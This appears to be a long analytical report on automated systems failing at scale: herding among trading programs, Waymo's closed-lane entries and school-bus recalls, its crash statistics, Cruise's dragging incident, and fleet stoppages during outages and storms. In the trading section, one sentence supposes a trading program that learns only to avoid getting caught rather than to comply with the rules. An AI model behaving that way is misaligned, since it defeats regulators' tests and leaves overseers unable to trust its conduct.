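Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They have an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that firms have been cautious. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, observed in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous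 AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

Limiting autonomy protects less against herding than against collusion by trading programs. If a hundred fund managers ask similar models to analyse the same bad news and all get similar advice to sell, they may sell together even though a person approves every order. Using models for research may be low-risk for each firm, but it can also make the firms' decisions correlated.

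### Testing programs together

Systems can each meet their specifications and still do harm as a group. A pricing program that finds the most profitable price is working properly, and so is a fund's program that sells when its losses reach a limit. As with feedback loops, testing either program alone will not show that customers are overpaying or that a hundred other funds have the same limit.

Hall therefore wants firms to test trading programs in simulated markets with other learning agents, and to keep testing them, because a program's behaviour can change as it and its rivals learn. He also wants stress tests that search for hidden incentives to amplify a shock. For now, as he understands it, firms often use neural networks to find trading signals, which they then build into simpler, more predictable programs. This makes each program easier to control, but it would not prevent herding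 if many firms found the same signals.

Because rivals' programs are secret, some of this work falls to central banks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding and rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden describes experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. The experiments could also explore remedies, including market-wide kill switches and agents whose objectives take account of the public interest.

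Hall also proposes training trading programs on the regulators' rule book, though he notes that a test would have to distinguish a program that has learned to comply from one that has learned only to avoid getting caught. Such training would help less with pricing programs like those in the simulations, because competition law mainly forbids agreements between rivals, and these programs can keep prices high without one.

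## Road conditions the designers did not foresee

A driverless car has few rivals on the road but will meet events nobody planned for, so the company that runs it limits where and when it drives. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car should be able to work.

In California, Waymo describes its domain in a statement and a map, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a version of both in November 2025. The company can narrow its domain much faster than it can correct its software. On 20 April 2026, the day an empty car drove on into floodwater, Waymo stopped sending cars to fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*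 (2026).

Before a trip, the company can check the map and the weather but not what will be on the road. If engineers described each scene by only 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or someone is directing traffic, they would have over a billion combinations, and these would still leave out any feature that nobody had thought of.

Designers learn only slowly from experience on the road which conditions they missed. If there were a million kinds of odd event, each occurring once in a billion miles on average, a fleet would meet an odd event about every thousand miles. But after 270 million miles, about the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by mid-2026, roughly three-quarters of the kinds would not have occurred even once.

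Most unusual events on the road do no harm. A car that has never encountered a sofa in the road can still steer around it as it would any other obstacle. An unusual event is dangerous when the car's usual response is wrong.

### From sensors to steering

A driverless car's software has to perceive what is around the car, predict what everything will do next, and plan a path. Some newer systems do all three in one neural network.

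Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It may mislabel an unfamiliar object or keep changing its label, as happened in 2018 before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, which is hard when people behave unusually. For example, a construction worker may step backwards into a lane, or a police officer may deliberately drive slowly across several lanes.

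In a common design, the car's planning software gives each possible path penalty points for risk, discomfort, delay and broken traffic rules, and the car takes the path with the fewest points. Suppose braking hard behind a stopped lorry adds 10 points and driving between two traffic cones adds 8. The car will drive between the cones, even if it has recognised them perfectly. The designers may have chosen sensible numbers for a street with one stray cone but not thought of a freeway where cones protect a road crew.

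### Sixteen entries into closed lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into lanes that road crews had closed. The April and May entries below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the dates of the November entries come from the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

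| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past a ramp-closure sign |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones from the next lane |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Entered an active closure |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them. In May, the cars entered the construction zone in a different way. According to Waymo, they failed to recognise it (a perception fault), gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard (a planning fault), or both. Human drivers treat a row of cones as a barrier even where a car could fit through the gaps.

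Waymo stopped freeway trips on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall was a software update, since Waymo owns all 3,871 affected cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it might already be in one, so the car did not have to be sure before acting. Slowing from 65 to 25 miles an hour removes about 85 per cent of a car's kinetic energy, so a car that has driven into a construction zone by mistake can do much less damage. However, a slow car is a hazard in an open lane, so Waymo could not make its cars slow down at every cone.

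By 29 June every driverless car had the update. Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but news reports date the return to late July. The filing may refer to driving without passengers, and the news reports to public rides.

Three cars entered the closure on US 101 just over four months after the update. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

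On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. The order became public on 17 November, which some outlets give as its date. A DMV spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), said the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV set no date for a decision.

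Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said nobody had been hurt on US 101 and no car had hit anything. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

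Fifteen of the sixteen entries happened on just three days, which suggests that they were connected, although Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". One would expect this pattern from a common-mode failure, in which the number of entries depends on how many cars pass before someone intervenes. If the cars on 18 May arrived a few minutes apart, a warning from the first could have kept most of the others out. Waymo's June changes partly addressed this by giving remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

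Waymo had now made two rounds of changes, each in response to particular entries into closed lanes, and its cars had entered closed lanes again after both. The June update may have corrected the faults it targeted, since the cars could have got in by a different route in November. Either way, the DMV's demand for evidence about construction zones in general seems reasonable.

A regulator can also reduce surprises by having information about road conditions sent to driverless cars. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Road authorities could announce planned closures in a similar way. Such notices would help much less with a traffic break, which an officer may start without warning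 and which moves along the road.

The same rules allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather in which it operates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A regulator can therefore remove one setting from the operational design domain without stopping the rest of the service.

### Stopped school buses

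American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and the folding stop sign on its side extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week.

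The fault came from the interaction of two parts of the software, each sensible on its own. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, a software release to most of the fleet changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. The fault resembles Knight Capital's, where engineers moved a counter and broke an old function that relied on it.

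Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, though none of the cars had hit anyone.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and then drove past its extended stop arms. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff answer the cars' questions from a distance but do not steer them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. This account comes from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped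 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car had correctly stopped and an assistant then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass what may be a school bus. The extra wait would do little harm, since the bus usually moves off soon.

The NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its inquiries, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The safety specialist Phil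 Koopman had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

Koopman is clearly right that the violations did not stop. It is harder to say whether they became rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the time since then. For example, if there had been 50 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next nine months of school, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters. The total number of incidents would help settle this, but it is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

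Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of that time, and police do not cite every violation. The evidence best fits a fix that removed one cause of the violations but left others, including mistaken answers from remote staff.

### What the crash figures compare

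Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these episodes might suggest. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. It also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

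A reduction of 82 per cent means that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's figure comes from crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with NHTSA. Its analysts calculate the human figure by dividing the injury crashes in police records by an estimate of the miles people drive in the same cities. They then adjust the result for the areas where Waymo drives most and for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

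The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and it favours Waymo. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, correcting for them raises the human rate by half. Without that correction, Waymo would have 73 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82 per cent fewer, so an error in the estimate could not account for most of the difference.

Researchers, mostly from Waymo, published earlier versions of the comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One covered 7.1 million miles. A later one, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Peer review supports the method, but both papers predate Waymo's public freeway service and the software release that caused the first school-bus recall.

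Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its past miles may be a poor guide to its present cars. The school-bus fault illustrates how little a temporary problem can change an average. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the roughly nine weeks before the fault was fully corrected, or 7 per cent of the 270 million. If the faulty release had doubled the injury-crash rate during those weeks, the reduction over the whole period would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent.

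The record still has some value despite Reimer's objection. It averages over many versions of the software, so it would be badly misleading about the current version only if that version were far worse than its predecessors, and it could also be better. But the record provides much more evidence about city streets than about freeways, where Waymo had carried the public for only a few months before the May pause.

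### How many miles would prove the cars safe

Deaths matter most but are the hardest to measure, because they are so rare. If fatal events happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To have confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a company must drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 1 − *C*. This gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

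Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They set *r* to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so *n* is about 275 million miles. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

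Waymo's total is very close to that distance, but the formula assumes no deaths, and each death raises the distance needed. At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo and then being struck by another vehicle.

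| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence of beating the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the average human rate, one would expect about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles. Even if the two deaths above were the only ones, drivers with that average rate would have two or fewer about 44 per cent of the time. The two deaths are therefore no evidence that Waymo's cars are deadlier than human drivers, and very little evidence that they are less deadly.

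Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but leaving them out would make the comparison unfair, because the human rate includes deaths in all crashes, whoever was to blame. If only deaths caused by a Waymo counted, and there were none, the company could be almost 95 per cent confident of beating the average. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, since it covers rural highways as well as city streets.

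For now, the injury figures are therefore much stronger evidence than the death figures. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82 per cent reduction leaves 180. Chance would typically move that number by about 13 either way, so it could not explain a difference of 820.

The calculation also makes Reimer's objection more serious for deaths. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and averaged roughly 3.5 million miles a week over the following year. At that pace, a single version of the software would need about a year and a half to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo replaces its software long before that.

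A regulator can test how a car handles a particular danger with far fewer trials. By the same formula, a car that handles 300 construction zones in a row without a mistake has, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below 1 per cent in such zones. This holds only if the 300 zones are a fair sample of those on the road, because 300 passes through one arrangement of cones would show very little about how the car handles a different one.

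### A good average and a shared fault

The crash record and the DMV's finding can both be right because they measure different things. Neither the three cars on US 101 nor the cars in the school-bus recall hit anyone, so none of these incidents counts as a crash in Waymo's figures.

An incident can be very dangerous without ending in a crash. If each entry into a closed lane had a 1 per cent chance of killing a worker, sixteen entries would still have an 85 per cent chance of causing no deaths. Each entry would be as dangerous as about 900,000 miles of average human driving. The sixteen together would add only 0.16 expected deaths to a record of 270 million miles, too few to change the average noticeably, but road crews would bear nearly all the risk.

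Waymo's average is good evidence about whether its cars should be on the road at all, but much weaker evidence about whether they should drive past road crews at freeway speed. The DMV's order matches this distinction, since it took the cars off freeways and left them on ordinary streets.

Under the order, some passengers will take a human-driven car instead, and others will spend longer on streets with more crossings and pedestrians. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways by as much as they appear to be in cities, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But there is little evidence about their safety on freeways, and the known fault there endangers people who never chose to ride in a Waymo. A ban therefore seems justified until the company can show that it has corrected the fault.

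Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal. With five times as many cars on the same roads, the seven entries of 18 May could have become 35, unless someone had stopped the others after the first few.

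## Safe stops that fail, and fleets that stop together

Waymo's cars endangered road crews by driving on when they should have stopped. But stopping can also do harm, and so can moving to a better place to stop.

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its designers have to give it a fallback for when it cannot continue its task. If the car only needs advice, it can send a question to remote assistance. A Waymo car usually proceeds once it has an answer, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If advice is not enough, or something has broken, the car can pull over or stop where it is.

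Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, matched these responses to the severity of the fault. A car with a fault that might impair its driving would pull over and park. If it lost part of its main driving software, it would slow down gradually while steering away from intersections. If it lost all of that software, it would brake quickly in its lane. Cars with the most serious faults therefore stopped in the worst places, because they could not safely drive to better ones.

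Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", though another choice may be safer. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

### Twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal when oncoming cars blocked her way, and she stopped in a traffic lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, throwing her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane, and fled.

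Cruise (2024) later released two reviews it had commissioned, a technical one by Exponent and a legal one by Quinn Emanuel. The table combines Exponent's timeline with Koopman's analysis of both reviews.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 miles an hour |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
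| 0.25 before | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 after | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 after | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second because its software had misjudged the collision. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but it was designed to pull over after a side impact, which the software treated as less severe. The software worked out the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

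Even a side impact should not have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to end. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot. Based on Exponent's account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Exponent found no broken part and no software malfunction that could have contributed. This combination of errors resembles what Perrow calls a normal accident, in which small failures interact in unexpected ways.

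The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended after 20 feet because the woman's body impeded a wheel, and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a fault in the car. This triggered a second fallback, which by luck cut short the harm the first was doing.

The remote assistants, who worked in Arizona, connected while the car was still moving. According to interview notes in Quinn Emanuel's report, one of them had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. If the software had waited even ten seconds before moving the car, an assistant might have told it to stay stopped. Koopman recommends a brief wait after any collision. He suggests Cruise may have made its cars quick to clear the lane because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

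The reviews also differ from Koopman's analysis on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver probably could not have avoided her, and that the car might not have either, even if its software had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. Koopman therefore seems right that the car had time to stop, but only if its software had treated a collision in the next lane as a danger in the car's own lane. The software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian separately, without accounting for a possible collision between them.

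### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and the mayor's office that day. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue".

The staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. They had agreed to show the video without describing it and to answer any questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. City police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without interruptions, asked about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency.

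Cruise's engineers had meanwhile asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the fault. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, any of which could have made the same mistake in the three weeks before the DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

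Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and wrote a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a newspaper report listed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports.

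The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it did not find enough evidence that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), who writes about driverless cars for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions.

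In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid prosecution if the company kept to the terms, but it is still hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion.

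Koopman thinks the lack of disclosure arguably did more to shut Cruise down than the crash itself. The lack of disclosure also did practical harm, because a regulator that does not know a car moved after a crash cannot ask whether the rest of the fleet would do the same.

### Seven thousand dark signals

Waiting for a person would have helped in the Cruise crash, but two years later Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco while waiting for people.

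At 1:09 p.m. on Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation began to cut power to parts of the city. The outage peaked about two hours later and affected some 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark across the city, where Waymo operated about 1,000 cars. Some cars stopped before intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, so drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported.

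Waymo suspended its service that evening, hours after the first signals failed. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be off the road immediately, after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Tow-truck operators told reporters they had spent hours removing Waymos before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The assistants fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

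Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages, and the company was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for police and firefighters.

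Several experts had suspected that the cars lost contact with the assistants because the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's explanation makes a total loss of contact unlikely, since requests must have reached the assistants for a backlog to form. Patchy coverage could still have made the delays worse. Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the trouble came from the backlog alone.

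### A queue with invented numbers

A fleet that works well on an ordinary day can stop working within minutes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 assistants, and each assistant needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. If each moving car asks once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time.

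Now suppose the signals go dark and each moving car sends a request every five minutes. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 80. Cars therefore join the queue faster than they leave it, until 600 are standing and only 400 are still moving. Those 400 send 80 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing, and each car waits about 7.5 minutes for an answer. About 380 cars are already standing after the first five minutes.

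More generally, if the assistants can answer *c* questions a minute and each car drives for *T* minutes between questions, at most *cT* cars can keep moving, however many the company owns. The table applies this limit to fleets of different sizes, with the same 40 assistants and one question per car every five minutes of driving.

| Cars on the road | Moving | Waiting or getting an answer | Time stopped per question |
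|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 270 | about 30 | half a minute |
| 700 | 400 | 300 | 3.75 minutes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 20 minutes |

All 40 assistants are busy once there are 440 cars, with 400 moving and 40 getting an answer. Each additional car only lengthens the queue. The company could take 560 of the 1,000 cars off the road without reducing the number moving. It could also clear the queue by employing 100 assistants, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

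Waymo's remedy was to have its cars request help less often. In this example, if each car sent a request every 15 minutes instead of every five, the assistants would receive about 67 requests a minute, which they could handle. Another option would be to send one answer to every car approaching the same intersection. This would save the assistants a great deal of work, but one wrong answer would send all of those cars across.

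Real queues can be worse than this, because stopped cars can block each other. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the most striking feature of the photographs from the blackout is that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Suppose ten robotaxis are stopped in a line, and the assistants reach the nine at the back before the one in front. They spend four and a half minutes on nine answers, and no car moves. When the road clears, some of the nine may have to request help again.

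Smith suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He also thinks the industry standard should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. He argues that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a person must be ready to take over.

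### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the driverless-taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan, where the service had more than 1,000 cars. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. and that police suspected a system failure. There were some minor collisions, but nobody was hurt.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. He repeatedly tried to reach customer service but got no answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". He could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes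 took nearly two hours.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system, because so many stopped at once. If he is right, this was a common-mode failure outside the cars, and more assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have reached them. In San Francisco, more assistants could have shortened Waymo's queue. A car without a connection needs to be able to reach the roadside by itself, as Zhu said the Wuhan cars ideally should have done.

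Stopping in the lane may have been defensible for one car that had lost contact on an otherwise normal evening, since other drivers can usually get around it. But when a hundred cars stop at once, they block the roads that tow trucks and company staff need to reach them. Testing the fallback on a single car will not reveal this problem.

### Leaving before the storm

A company has time to prepare for a storm, unlike a blackout or a lost connection. Waymo followed the forecast and took some cars off the road before heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026. It then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

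The pause came too late to prevent some disruption. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped in front of floodwater on Oak Street, in one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes a passenger who had spent an hour and a half crossing the city. His car had pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach the company's support line and guessed that it was overloaded.

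Stopping before the water was sensible for the car and anyone in it. In April an empty Waymo had driven into a flood, and on the morning of the November storm firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city. But a car that stops in the only shallow lane shifts some of the danger to everyone behind it. A better fallback would have been to turn onto another road before the flooded stretch.

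Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo stopped its entire San Francisco service before the next storm arrived, with no date for its return (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*). Forecasters predicted heavy rain and king tides, which are unusually high tides that can worsen flooding (St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

Withdrawing early seems to have worked better. Reports from 18 November describe several stuck cars, while in the blackout Waymos blocked intersections across the city for hours. The comparison is imperfect because the floods closed some streets, the blackout darkened signals over a wide area, and Waymo had changed its software in between. In the invented queue, cutting the fleet from 1,000 cars to 700 halves the wait but still leaves 300 cars standing, which suggests why a partial withdrawal could help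 without solving the problem.

A complete withdrawal guarantees that no robotaxi carrying passengers will block a flooded street, but some passengers will then travel with human drivers, who may be less safe, though Waymo's good crash record is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive in floods. Others may have no easy alternative. Smith wants emergency planners to allow for large numbers of people who depend on driverless cars, and an open-ended pause would be much more serious in a city where many residents had given up their own cars.

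In a blackout or an earthquake, the first sign of trouble may be a growing queue of requests for help. In the invented example, once the cars begin asking every five minutes, the assistants fall a full minute behind in less than a minute. A company could program its system to stop accepting new rides at that point and send each car to the nearest legal parking space before it reaches another dark signal. This becomes harder late in a blackout, because a car stuck in a jam has nowhere to go, and a car that can't move without an answer has to wait for one before leaving.

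Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written on the subject with Smith, wants regulators to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. In at least one drill, the organisers should cut the cars' data connection without warning the assistants.

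## Human supervisors who cannot intervene in time

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote assistants only had to answer the questions the cars sent them, and they still fell behind. Many other systems depend on a supervisor who watches and is supposed to step in without being asked.

A machine that needs a person to approve each action will wait if that person falls asleep, but one that a person only watches will carry on. The two arrangements can look much the same on an organisation chart. Approval slows down every action, so firms usually choose a watcher for anything fast. Approval can also become a formality. Someone who has to approve 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one button.

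### Four steps and a deadline

A watcher has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Each step takes time, and the remedy itself may take more. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would have covered in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. If it would hit something in *T* seconds at its present speed, the driver can stop in time only if

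notice + understand + decide + act < *T* − *v*/2*a*

With hard braking on a dry road, *v*/2*a* is about 1.1 seconds at 45 miles an hour and 1.9 seconds at 75.

At Knight Capital, staff took longest to understand the problem, partly because they had to remember the position limits that their monitoring screen didn't show. In a car, deciding whether to intervene can cause the delay. A supervisor who sees someone in the road may wait to find out whether the car will brake, instead of braking as a driver would. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels 66 feet during each second of waiting.

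### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg shortly before 10 p.m. as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, was in the driver's seat. The table is based on the car's data and the video of Vasquez, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

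| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
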